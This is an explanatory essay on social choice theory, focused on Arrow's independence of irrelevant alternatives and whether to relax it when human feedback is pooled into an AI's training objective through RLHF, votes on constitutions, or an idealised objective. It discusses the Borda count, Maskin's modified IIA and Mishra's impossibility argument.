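# Relaxing Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives When Aggregating Human Preferences into an AI's Objective

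## What does independence of irrelevant alternatives require, and where does it arise in setting an AI's objective?

Social choice theory studies methods for combining several people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, first published in 1950. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of conditions that each look modest on their own. One of these conditions, which very few voting methods in use satisfy, is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two against each other.

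The theorem matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models on the judgments of many people, who disagree about how a model should behave. Training requires a single target, so the developer has to combine these conflicting judgments. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that where the disagreement is genuine, this step is not only statistical estimation but also preference aggregation, which is the subject of social choice theory.

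### Arrow's conditions and his theorem

An option, or "alternative" in the literature, is anything people can rank, such as a candidate, a tax policy or a chatbot's reply. Each person ranks all the options from best to worst, possibly with ties, and a profile is the list of everyone's rankings. A social welfare function is a rule that turns any profile into one collective ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with an example in which three people rank three options. Person 1 ranks them A, B, C; person 2 ranks them B, C, A; person 3 ranks them C, A, B. If they decide each pair by majority vote, A beats B (persons 1 and 3 prefer it) and B beats C (persons 1 and 2 prefer it), but C beats A (persons 2 and 3 prefer it). This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other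 option in pairwise votes. There is none here, because each option loses to one of the other two.

Arrow did not go through voting methods one by one to see which of them escaped this trouble. He wrote down properties that a good method might have and asked which methods have them all. In the form that is now standard, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain. The rule must give a result for every possible profile. With ties allowed, one person can rank three options in 13 ways, so three people can produce 2,197 profiles, and the rule has to cope with each.
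- A complete and transitive output. The result must rank every pair of options, if only as a tie, and if it puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it must put x at least as high as z. This excludes cycles.
- Weak Pareto. If every person strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y.
- Non-dictatorship. There is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everybody else thinks.
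- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions. With two options, majority voting satisfies them all. In the 1950 version, instead of weak Pareto, Arrow required that an option never fall in the collective ranking because it rose in people's rankings, and that no pair of options have a collective order fixed in advance.

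### What the independence condition compares

Formally, IIA is a condition on any two profiles over the same fixed set of options. If every individual ranks x against y the same way in both profiles, then the collective ranking of x against y must also be the same in both. Individuals' other rankings may differ between the profiles, including where they place a third option relative to x and y.

The encyclopedia pairs its first example with a second profile to show this:

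| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Person 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| Person 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

In both profiles, person 1 prefers A to C and the other two prefer C to A, so a rule that satisfies IIA has to rank A and C the same way both times. Pairwise majority voting does, because C beats A two to one in each profile. The Borda count, which violates IIA, gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot and ranks options by their totals. In the first profile A, B and C all score 3, so A and C tie. In the second, C scores 3 and A scores 2, so C ranks above A. The group's ranking of A and C changes only because people rank B differently.

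Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a condition on pairs of profiles, even though only one profile describes what people actually prefer. Arrow's reason for considering more than one was that people have to settle on a rule before they know what the preferences will be. A developer who fixes a training procedure before any annotator has judged a response is in the same position.

IIA also allows a rule to consider facts other than preferences, such as wealth or rights. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and compare a small transfer from Peter to Paul with the same transfer in a world where Paul is the rich one. The preferences are identical in the two cases, since each man wants more for himself. A rule can still favour the first transfer and reject the second without violating IIA, because IIA only restricts the information about preferences that the rule may use for each pair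 of options. It doesn't require the rule to treat two pairs alike when people's preferences over them are the same.

### Two other conditions with the same name

Part of the confusion over IIA goes back to Arrow's own illustration. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow imagines an election in which a candidate dies after voters have submitted their rankings. He argued that officials should remove the dead candidate from each list and use the order of those who remain, since otherwise the result would depend on whether the death came before or after polling day. He also gave a numerical example using the Borda count. Two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 7 points, and z has 5. If y is removed and the votes are recounted, x and z tie on 4 points, even though every voter had ranked y below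 x.

Menu consistency fails here. It requires that removing an unchosen option leave the choice unchanged. Menu consistency compares choices from two sets of options while everybody's preferences stay the same, whereas Arrow's condition compares two preference profiles over one set of options. Arrow remarked, a page after his example of the candidate who dies, that his condition assumes a fixed set of options.

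A rule can satisfy one of these conditions and violate the other. Suppose the officials run the Borda count once, over all four candidates, and then cross y off the finished ranking. Then x stays above z, and the tie in Arrow's example appears only if someone recounts without y. With any rule that produces a ranking, crossing out a lower option leaves the top option in place, so the Borda count used this way satisfies menu consistency. It still violates IIA.

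Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, brings the dead candidate inside Arrow's framework by treating a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. If y moves to the bottom of all three lists in Arrow's example, nobody's order of x and z changes, but the Borda totals for x and z become 7 each. This version of the example violates IIA because the collective result for x and z changes even though the set of options and every voter's ranking of x and z stay the same. Scholars still disagree about whether Arrow had mixed up two conditions when he wrote the original. Salles (2023), in *The possibility of generalized social choice functions*, treats the menu condition separately, naming it after the mathematician John Nash, and obtains both possibility and impossibility results for it.

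The other condition with this name comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and concerns choices that are partly random. Suppose a diner picks soup twice as often as salad when those are the only two dishes. Under Luce's condition, the ratio stays at two to one when the kitchen adds fish, however often the diner orders the fish. In the resulting rule, each option has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all available options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that this rule is equivalent to the multinomial logit model, a standard tool in economics. Luce's condition is an assumption about how a single person chooses, whereas Arrow's restricts how to combine different people's rankings into a collective one. Arrow's condition would apply equally if none of those people chose randomly.

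### Comparisons pooled into a reward model

Aggregation enters an AI's objective in at least three places, and what counts as an option differs between them. The most common is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a pretrained language model, show people two of its responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a numerical score, to these choices. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y to response z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r(y) and r(z) are the two scores. This probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and about 88 per cent if y scores 2 higher than z. Fitting the reward model means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Finally, the developers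 train the language model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The Bradley–Terry model is Luce's rule for a menu of two, with e^r as the weight of each response. RLHF therefore builds in Luce's assumption, often called independence of irrelevant alternatives, about the person who compares the responses. Whether the ranking from the pooled data satisfies Arrow's condition is a separate question.

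Here the options are the responses a model could give to a prompt. Arrow's condition requires the reward model's ranking of two responses to depend only on how people judge those two against each other. The set of possible responses is effectively unbounded, so annotators cannot see every option as voters do on a ballot. They compare a sparse sample of responses two at a time, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues point out that it must also generalise to new prompts and from the annotators to a wider population.

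The method treats annotators as interchangeable, so it counts their disagreements as noise around a shared standard. This is reasonable when a question has a right answer, but when people hold different values, there may be no shared standard to recover. The fitting procedure then combines their preferences using a voting rule that nobody explicitly chose and that is closely related to the Borda count.

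### An explicit vote over responses or principles

A developer could instead put the options to a vote and state which voting rule it uses. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues for using social choice methods openly like this. Deciding what people should vote on is difficult. In principle, every possible setting of a neural network's parameters could be an option, but no voter could make sense of such a ballot. Voters could manage a short list of responses to one prompt. The options could also be probability distributions over responses, since a language model samples its responses at random anyway and a controversial question may not deserve the same answer every time.

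People can also vote on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles (the "constitution") and a language model judges responses against it, doing part of the work of human annotators. Bai and colleagues say they chose their first list in a fairly ad hoc way, and Conitzer and colleagues ask how to combine many people's views into a representative constitution. Voters could rank single principles or choose between complete constitutions. In the second case, the number of options grows very quickly: if each of 20 principles can be included or left out, there are 2^20, or just over a million, possible constitutions. Applying a finished constitution still requires judgment, because its principles can conflict.

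An explicit vote makes the choice of voting rule visible, and that choice can determine the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three rules produce three different winners from the same 23 ballots. The ballots contain a majority cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count ranks the options C, B, A. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, ranks them A, B, C. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority and ranks them B, C, A.

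### An idealised objective for humanity

The third setting is more a thought experiment than a training method. Suppose a very capable AI had to act on behalf of everyone, and its designers wanted its objective to reflect humanity's preferences. The options would then be outcomes, meaning whole states of the world or whole futures.

This is the closest of the three to what Arrow had in mind. The objects of choice in his 1950 paper are "social states", which he defined as complete descriptions of who owns what, who does which work, how much of each resource goes into each activity, and how much the community spends on collective undertakings. He assumed that every individual can rank all conceivable social states by any standard they think relevant. A believer in equality, for example, might rank them by how evenly they distribute income. Arrow called such rankings values, as distinct from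 tastes, which concern only a person's own consumption, and he wanted a social welfare function to combine people's values.

Nobody can write down a ranking of every possible future, so any procedure that people could carry out would have to start from a limited selection of outcomes, described in somebody's words. Under a rule that violates IIA, the order of two outcomes on that list could then depend on which others the designers had included. The question of what happens when an option is added or dropped would not arise if the list really contained all conceivable states of the world.

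## Why is this the condition that usually gets dropped?

Anyone who combines people's rankings has to give up at least one of Arrow's five conditions, in principle any of them. Since the 1950s, theorists have worked out what follows from weakening each one, and they have found serious drawbacks for every condition except IIA.

### The conflict with three voters

A small case with slightly stronger assumptions than Arrow's shows where the conflict comes from. The rule must treat all voters alike, rather than just exclude a dictator, so swapping two people's ballots changes nothing. It must also treat all options alike, so renaming the options only renames them in the result.

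Suppose three voters rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy, which produces a majority cycle. Since the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, under IIA its verdict on each pair depends only on how the votes split. Every pair here splits two to one, so all three must get the same verdict. If the majority wins each pair, x is above y, y above z and z above x, which is a cycle, and if the minority wins, the cycle is reversed. The rule must therefore rank all three pairs as ties, and by IIA it must do the same for a two-to-one split in every other profile.

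Suppose one voter has the ranking xyz and two have zxy. The voters prefer z to x by two to one, and z to y by two to one, so z ties with both. Transitivity then makes x tie with y. But all three voters prefer x to y, so weak Pareto requires x to be strictly above y, and the conditions contradict each other.

The argument needs IIA to carry the verdict from one profile to the other. The Borda count also ties all three options in the cycle, but in the second profile it gives x and z 4 points each and y only 1. A two-to-one split between y and z therefore ends in a tie in the cycle and a clear win for z in the second profile, because the count also depends on where voters place x.

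Arrow's theorem doesn't assume that the rule treats everybody alike. *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel, 2009) uses pivotal voters to prove the theorem for rankings without ties. Under IIA, the rule decides each pair of options separately, as a yes-or-no question such as whether a is better than b. A voter is pivotal for a pair if, for some combination of the other voters' answers, changing this voter's answer changes the result. Weak Pareto guarantees that each pair has at least one pivotal voter.

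Suppose Ann is pivotal for a against b, and Ben is pivotal for b against c. Fix the other answers on these two pairs so that Ann decides between a and b while Ben decides between b and c. Let Ann's answer to "is c better than a?" be the opposite of her answer to "is b better than c?", and let everyone else's be the opposite of their answer to "is a better than b?". No individual's ranking is then circular, whatever Ann and Ben answer on their own pairs. But however the rule ranks c and a, Ann and Ben can answer so that the collective ranking is circular. The only way to prevent this is for the same person to be the sole pivotal voter for every pair, and under weak Pareto that person is a dictator. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2025) stays even closer to Condorcet's example, with a simple procedure that finds a contradictory profile for any non-dictatorial rule.

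### Weakening transitivity

The three-voter proof relies on ties being transitive, which one could reject. Arrow later defended transitivity because it makes a collective choice independent of the path taken to it. In the majority cycle of A, B and C, a group that votes on A against B and then puts the winner up against C ends with C. If it starts with B against C, it ends with A. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that path independence doesn't need full transitivity. Strict preference must be transitive, but ties need not be, and Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions.

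The rules that become available are unattractive. Gibbard proved in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014, dating back to 1969) that each of them is a "liberum veto oligarchy". Under such a rule, a particular set of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and the result is a tie whenever they don't. A dictatorship is the special case in which that set has one member. If the rule treats everybody alike, the set has to be the whole group, so a vote of 999 to 1 among annotators produces a tie.

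A still weaker requirement is acyclicity, which means only that strict collective preferences never form a cycle, but it can give one person a veto. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein proved the best-known result in 1972, and Ferejohn and Grether (1977) restate it in *Some new impossibility theorems*. It assumes positive responsiveness: if x and y tie and someone then raises x above y, x moves ahead. Any acyclic rule that satisfies this condition, Pareto and IIA has a vetoer, a person whose strict preference for x over y always prevents the group from ranking y above x.

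Blau and Deb proved a version in 1977 that bears more directly on AI, because it depends on the number of options, and a language model can easily produce more responses to a prompt than a developer has annotators. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) reports the result for acyclic rules that satisfy IIA, treat options alike and never penalise an option for rising in someone's ranking. Under such a rule, however the voters are divided into groups, at least one group has a veto when its members agree, as long as there are no more groups than options. If 1,000 annotators rank 10 responses and are divided into 10 groups of 100, at least one group can block a result that the other 900 people want. With 1,000 responses, a single annotator can do so. Even without the requirement to treat options alike, Blair and Pollak (1982) showed in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* that whenever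 options outnumber people, somebody can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions.

Supermajority voting shows how quickly the requirement becomes impractical as options are added. Under one such rule, x beats y only if more than (m − 1)/m of the voters with a preference between them prefer x, where m is the number of options. This rule never produces cycles, but x needs more than two-thirds of those voters with three options, more than 90 per cent with 10, and more than 99.9 per cent with 1,000. Holliday and Kelley note that any lower threshold that produces more strict preferences also makes cycles possible.

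One could also keep majority voting and hope that cycles are rare. If n voters choose their rankings of three options at random, Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a non-dictatorial rule satisfying IIA and Pareto will produce a cycle with probability at least 1/6^n, which is negligible for any large group. But Mossel reports follow-up work with a stronger lower bound, which does not shrink as the number of voters grows, for rules that stay a given distance from those that satisfy IIA and transitivity exactly. Actual preferences are not random, so this bound doesn't predict how often real groups would cycle, but it does mean that a developer can't count on a large number of annotators to eliminate cycles.

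### Weakening Pareto

Weak Pareto seems the hardest condition to object to, and dropping it gains very little. Suppose a rule need not respect unanimity, but for any two alternatives x and y there must be some profile in which it ranks x strictly above y. Murakami in 1968 and Wilson in 1972 showed that any such rule that satisfies IIA and always produces a complete and transitive ranking has either a dictator or an inverse dictator, someone whose strict preferences the group always reverses.

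If even that requirement is dropped, a few rules without a dictator exist, and Mossel describes all of them for rankings without ties. Each rule sorts the options into tiers whose order no vote can change. Within a tier of three or more options, one person's ranking decides, either as it stands or in reverse. The group can decide in some other way, such as by majority, only in a tier of exactly two. With 1,000 responses in 500 tiers of two, people's preferences would settle 500 of the 499,500 pairs, and whoever designed the tiers would settle the rest. This may be a reasonable way to enforce a few absolute rules, but it hardly aggregates preferences.

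Dropping non-dictatorship itself would defeat the purpose of asking more than one person.

### Restricting what people may prefer

Real disagreement is often more orderly than the unrestricted domain condition allows for. In 1948 Duncan Black identified the best-known orderly case, single-peaked preferences. All the options lie on one line, and each person has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they lie from that point in either direction.

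The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa ranks hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks warm, hot, cold. Majority voting puts warm first, hot second and cold last. Black proved that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always gives a transitive ranking, with the median voter's favourite on top. With an even number, ties can break transitivity, but adding an imaginary voter with single-peaked preferences fixes this. So a group can fully satisfy IIA when its members' preferences are single-peaked along the same line.

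This is hard to assume about the behaviour of a general-purpose AI system. Suppose three people judge replies to a medical question: a full answer, a heavily hedged answer and a plain refusal. These seem to lie on a line from open to cautious, with the hedged answer in the middle. But one person may think that a model should either answer properly or decline, and so rank them full, refusal, hedged. If the second person ranks them refusal, hedged, full and the third hedged, full, refusal, then majorities prefer full to refusal, refusal to hedged, and hedged to full. The cycle returns even though only one person ranks the middle option last.

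Replies also differ in several respects at once, such as length, tone and political slant. When options vary continuously along even two dimensions and there are at least three voters, every option almost always loses a majority vote to some other option. A series of majority votes can then lead from any option to any other, including one that everybody likes less than the starting point. It would not help much if preferences over most replies followed a simple pattern, because a typical proof of a theorem like Arrow's needs only three options over which people may hold any preferences. The developer would have to know that no such set of three existed among all the replies a model could give.

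List and colleagues found some evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to a single line. Annotators who label responses separately don't deliberate, although a citizens' assembly drafting principles for a model might. Holliday and Kelley also object that any rule with a restricted domain is impractical, because no institution can write into its constitution that it will throw out all the ballots and announce no result if they fail some mathematical condition. A developer who has paid for annotations and needs a reward model is in much the same position.

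### What remains when IIA goes

Relaxing IIA changes little in existing practice, and it doesn't require giving anyone a veto or limiting what people may prefer. Maskin observes that virtually every social welfare function that people use or theorists study satisfies unrestricted domain, Pareto and non-dictatorship, but very few satisfy IIA. Plurality voting, which ranks candidates by how many voters put them first, and instant-runoff voting both meet the first three conditions and violate IIA. Groups have long managed without IIA, though that doesn't prove these rules are good.

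Conitzer and colleagues reach the same conclusion for AI alignment. They write that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoers when aggregating rankings requires weakening IIA, so that the collective order of two options depends partly on preferences involving other options. Their conclusion applies to ordinal information, meaning who prefers what to what. Richer inputs such as ratings change the problem.

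Holliday and Kelley also argue that IIA is mistaken in itself, not just costly to keep. They compare two profiles with three voters each. The rankings are abc, bac and abc in the first, and abc, bca and cab in the second. Two of the three voters prefer a to b in both. In the first, everyone ranks c last, so it is natural to rank a above b. The second is a cycle, and a rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally cannot rank any option above another without arbitrarily breaking the symmetry or producing a cyclic result. In their terms, a has the same advantage over b in both profiles, but the standard this advantage must meet depends on the rest of the profile, and IIA wrongly holds that standard fixed.

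Holliday and Kelley's alternative keeps more of IIA than the Borda count does. A change in preferences about other options can turn a strict ranking of x over y into a tie or leave the two unranked, but can never reverse it. This weaker condition still conflicts with Arrow's remaining conditions, so they also relax part of transitivity. That allows several appealing rules, including a version of ranked pairs. Whether to relax IIA and how far to relax it are therefore separate decisions.

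### The case for keeping IIA in full

The most familiar argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin uses an example based on the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Share of voters | With Rubio in contention | With Rubio last on every ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

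With Rubio in contention, Trump wins a plurality vote with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. With Rubio at the bottom of every ballot, as if he were not running, Kasich wins with 60 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind about Trump and Kasich. Rubio is a spoiler because he takes first places from Kasich without being able to win. IIA prevents this because a rule that satisfies it and ranks Kasich above Trump in one column must do so in the other.

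Runoffs don't solve the problem. If the groups of 25 and 35 per cent swap sizes, Kasich has the fewest first places and drops out, and Trump then beats Rubio. Maskin takes the danger of spoilers seriously but thinks full IIA is stronger than necessary to prevent them. His modified version also rules out spoilers, while letting the number of options a person places between x and y count as well.

IIA also limits the information a rule needs, since ranking x against y requires asking people only about x and y. This helps a developer, who can collect judgments on only a tiny fraction of possible responses. Arrow similarly argued in 1963 that, ideally, one can observe people's preferences among available options, but not among unavailable ones. Gerry Mackie objected in 2003 that IIA excludes far more than preferences about unavailable options. In the 2000 American presidential election, IIA would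 exclude voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln from the ranking of Bush and Gore, which seems right. But it would also exclude their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was as easy to observe as any other candidate's.

Dropping IIA can also let voters gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. Under the Borda count, B beats A by 8 points to 7. If the first voter falsely reports A, C, D, B, then B drops to 6 and A wins. A rule that satisfies IIA would prevent this, because the false report leaves every voter's order of A and B unchanged. Borda reportedly replied to this complaint that he had designed his method for honest people. Iain McLean argued in 2003 that voting methods should satisfy IIA because giving it up leads to "gross manipulability".

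IIA is connected to resistance to strategic voting, but insisting on it doesn't give a developer a safe alternative. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule always picks a single winner, can pick any of three or more options and has no dictator, then some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. When preferences are unrestricted, no acceptable rule satisfies full IIA anyway. The risk of strategic voting is therefore a reason to compare how easily people can manipulate the remaining rules.

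IIA can also exclude information that matters morally. Marc Fleurbaey gave an example about envy in 2007. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's basket, which depends on how they rank it against the division with the baskets swapped. Ann always favours moving an apple and an orange from Bob's basket to hers, and Bob always opposes it. Someone who cares about envy would oppose the move if the original division is envy-free and the new one isn't, and support it if the reverse is true. IIA requires the same verdict in both cases, because each person's ranking of the original and new divisions stays the same.

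### Mishra's impossibility argument and the replies

A developer could also keep every condition and conclude that the task is impossible. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, does this for RLHF. He treats the people who give feedback as voters and sequences of prompts and responses as the options. By Arrow's theorem, under any rule that satisfies Pareto, IIA and transitivity, one of those people determines every decision. Mishra concludes that no voting rule can align a model with everyone while treating all participants equally, which is how he understands democratic norms.

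That inference depends on counting IIA among the requirements of democracy, a choice Mishra does not defend separately. The Borda count gives every annotator the same weight and has no dictator, so it meets his standard of equal treatment. Arrow's theorem shows only that it must violate some other condition, and the one it violates is IIA. Conitzer and colleagues, who mention Mishra's paper only in passing, start from the same theorem but treat it as a reason to choose carefully among the rules that relax IIA.

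Mishra has a second argument, which relaxing IIA does not answer. Sen proved in 1970 that Pareto conflicts with even a minimal respect for individual rights. In his example, a prude and a lewd man consider who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, nobody reading ranks above the prude reading, and the lewd man reading ranks above nobody reading. But both men prefer the prude reading to the lewd man reading, so adding Pareto creates a cycle.

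Sen's theorem uses neither IIA nor transitivity. Mishra concludes from it that a model trained democratically through RLHF cannot respect the private preferences of more than one person. His example, about whether a model should call a political party fascist, does not produce this conflict, because one of his two annotators ranks the outputs in an order that respects every right Mishra assigns and every preference the two share. The theorem still holds, but it rules out only a guarantee across all possible preferences, so a model may still respect several people's private preferences in a particular case.

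In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, the student essayist aashishreddy contrasts Mishra with Korinek and Balwit, who argue in *Aligned with Whom?* (2024) that AI can still be partially aligned with society's values despite Arrow's theorem. They propose that an AI system follow society's preferences where people broadly agree, for instance on avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where they don't. This gives up a complete ranking and keeps only the comparisons that most people share.

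Even broad agreement can produce a cycle when there are many options. Suppose 21 people rank 21 options in the same circular order, but each starts one place further along. Then 20 of the 21 prefer each option to the next, and 20 prefer the last to the first. A threshold of 95 per cent would accept all of these preferences and so produce a cycle. Such a profile is extreme, and agreement about preventing deaths is unlikely to look like it. The fallback on rights has a different weakness, because Sen's theorem applies to it, as aashishreddy objects. In the example of the book, the two men disagree on both questions that rights settle and agree on the remaining one, but the result is still a cycle.

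Mishra recommends building models for particular groups of users and publishing the voting rule behind each one. Arrow's theorem still applies to a smaller group, since it needs only two people and three options. A smaller group helps only if its members' preferences are similar enough to rule out the troublesome profiles, so in practice narrow alignment restricts the domain by choosing the voters. Publishing the voting rule would be useful under any of these approaches, since the same ballots can produce different winners under different rules.

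## What does the Borda count learn from the other options?

Under a rule that violates IIA, people's opinions of a third option can change the collective ranking of two others. Maskin argues that with the Borda count this is often an advantage, because the third option's place on a ballot is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one of the two to the other. Arrow's framework allows a rule to use only rankings, so any information about strength of preference must come from them.

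### One change of mind about z

The argument starts from two profiles, which Maskin calls Scenario 3 and Scenario 4. In both, 55 per cent of voters rank the options y, x, z. The other 45 per cent rank them x, z, y in Scenario 3 and x, y, z in Scenario 4. He gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. This leads to the same collective rankings as counting the options below, since every option just gets one extra point per ballot. For every 100 voters, the totals are:

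| | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | x, z, y | x, y, z |
| 55 voters | y, x, z | y, x, z |
| Points for x | 245 | 245 |
| Points for y | 210 | 255 |
| Points for z | 145 | 100 |

In Scenario 3, x leads y by 35 points, and in Scenario 4, y leads x by 10. The only difference is that the 45 voters have moved y above z, which earns y another 45 points. IIA forbids this reversal because no voter has changed how they rank x against y.

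Majority voting puts y above x by 55 to 45 in both scenarios, so a defender of the Borda count has to explain why x should come first in Scenario 3, where more than half of the voters rank y first. The 45 who prefer x seem to care more, because each of them ranks another option between x and y, and none of the 55 does. If each place counts as one unit of preference, the 45 favour x by two units each, or 90 in total, and the 55 favour y by one unit each, or 55 in total, which gives x its lead of 35 points. In Scenario 4 everyone's preference is one unit strong, so the larger group wins.

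Maskin adds that the usual worry about vote splitting doesn't arise here. No voter ranks z first in either scenario, so z takes no first places from y.

### Why a place in the middle suggests a larger gap

Suppose an outside observer knows how a person ranks x, y and z but not how much the person values each. Call these values u(x), u(y) and u(z), and suppose that they come from some joint probability distribution that the observer doesn't know. Maskin assumes only that this distribution is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels x, y and z leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The observer has no reason in advance to expect x to be better than z, say, or closer in value to y. From this assumption it follows that

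E[ |u(x) − u(y)| given that z is between x and y ] > E[ |u(x) − u(y)| given that z is not between them ],

where E stands for the expected value. On average, the gap between x and y is larger when the person ranks z between them.

To see why, suppose the three values are 10, 6 and 0, and the observer doesn't know which belongs to which option. By exchangeability, all six assignments are equally likely. In three of them, the person prefers x to y. If z is in the middle, x is worth 10 and y is worth 0, a gap of 10. If z is at the bottom, x is worth 10 and y is worth 6, a gap of 4. If z is at the top, x is worth 6 and y is worth 0, a gap of 6. The gap is largest with z in the middle for any three different values, so averaging over all possible sets of values gives the inequality.

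The observer cannot tell whether the gap between x and y is larger when z is ranked first or when z is ranked last. In the example it is larger when z is first, because 6 is nearer to 10 than to 0, but with values of 10, 4 and 0 it would be larger when z is last. According to Maskin, the observer can therefore use z's position to judge the strength of the preference only by checking whether z lies between x and y.

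With three options, the average gaps also match the Borda count's points. The gap with z in the middle equals the sum of the other two gaps, so on average it is exactly twice the gap with z elsewhere. This match can fail with longer lists. If a person values four options at 6, 5, 1 and 0, neighbouring options differ by 2 on average, but options two places apart differ by 5, or two and a half times as much. Exchangeability is a reason to treat a wider gap in the ranking as a sign of a stronger preference, but it doesn't imply that every step is worth the same. The observer needs a further assumption to conclude that, such as that the values are independent draws from a uniform distribution.

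Maskin infers strength of preference because he sees no dependable way to measure it directly. People can show that they prefer x to y by choosing x when both are on offer, but no similar test shows how much they prefer it. Choices between lotteries produce a numerical scale, but they reflect people's attitudes to risk, and he doubts that these matter morally when the options themselves involve no risk.

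### Modified IIA

Maskin (2020), in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition*, had already proposed a weaker form of independence that lets a result reflect strength of preference, and the later article uses a similar one. If each person ranks x and y in the same order in two profiles, with the same number of options between them, modified IIA requires the collective ranking of x and y to be the same in both. It doesn't matter which options lie between x and y, or how the options above or below them are ordered. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) suggests "middle IIA" as a better name.

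The Borda count satisfies this condition because a ballot that ranks x three places above y gives x three more points than y, wherever the pair appears on the ballot. If every voter keeps the order of x and y and the number of options between them, each ballot contributes the same difference, so the difference between the totals stays the same. Modified IIA does not require x and y to be ranked the same way in Scenarios 3 and 4, because the 45 voters place z between x and y in only one of the scenarios.

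Plurality voting violates modified IIA in the example of Trump, Kasich and Rubio. When 25 per cent of the voters move Rubio from the top of their ballots to the bottom, the winner changes from Trump to Kasich, although no voter places Rubio between Trump and Kasich. Under the Borda count, Kasich leads Trump by 20 points per 100 voters in both cases. Instant-runoff voting passes this test but fails in the same way when the groups of 25 and 35 per cent swap sizes.

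Maskin's claim that modified IIA rules out spoilers depends on how he defines a spoiler. A candidate whom every voter ranks last counts as not running, so Scenario 4 is the race without z and Scenario 3 is the race after z enters. The winner changes from y to x, although z has no chance of winning and every voter prefers x to z. Many people would call z a spoiler. But the formal definition covers only a candidate whom some voters move from the bottom of their ballots to the top, and such a candidate is never ranked between two others. Modified IIA cannot prevent an option that enters between two others from changing the result, and it isn't meant to. Whether z has spoiled the vote or improved it depends on whether z's position is evidence of how much the voters care.

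### The conditions that single out the Borda count

Many rules might satisfy modified IIA, but Maskin proves that only one also satisfies six other conditions. Three of the six come from Kenneth May, who proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. The table lists all seven conditions, each with a rule that violates only that condition.

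| Condition | What it requires | A rule that violates only this |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | A collective ranking for every profile | Pairwise majority voting |
| Modified IIA | The same result for x and y if nobody changes their order or the number of options between them | Instant-runoff voting |
| Anonymity | The same result if people exchange ballots | A Borda count with extra weight for some voters |
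| Neutrality | Renaming the options only renames them in the result | A Borda count with bonus points for one option |
| Positive responsiveness | In profiles where every voter ranks x or y first, if some voters switch from y to x, x does not fall against y in the result, and a tie becomes a lead for x | A tie between all options, whatever the ballots |
| Ranking consistency | If separate groups all produce the same ranking without ties, its top option also comes top for the groups combined | A special rule for three options |
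| Continuity | If x ranks at least as high as y in a series of profiles, it also does so in the profile they converge on | A Borda count that breaks the tie in one particular profile |

Maskin requires positive responsiveness only for profiles in which every voter ranks x or y first, so that nearly all familiar rules satisfy it. Unrestricted domain and modified IIA extend this condition to every profile, because moving x, y and everything between them to the top of a ballot cannot change the result for x and y. Pareto and non-dictatorship also follow from the seven conditions. Almost every standard voting method, including instant-runoff voting and Kemeny's rule, satisfies ranking consistency, so modified IIA is what distinguishes the Borda count from the familiar alternatives.

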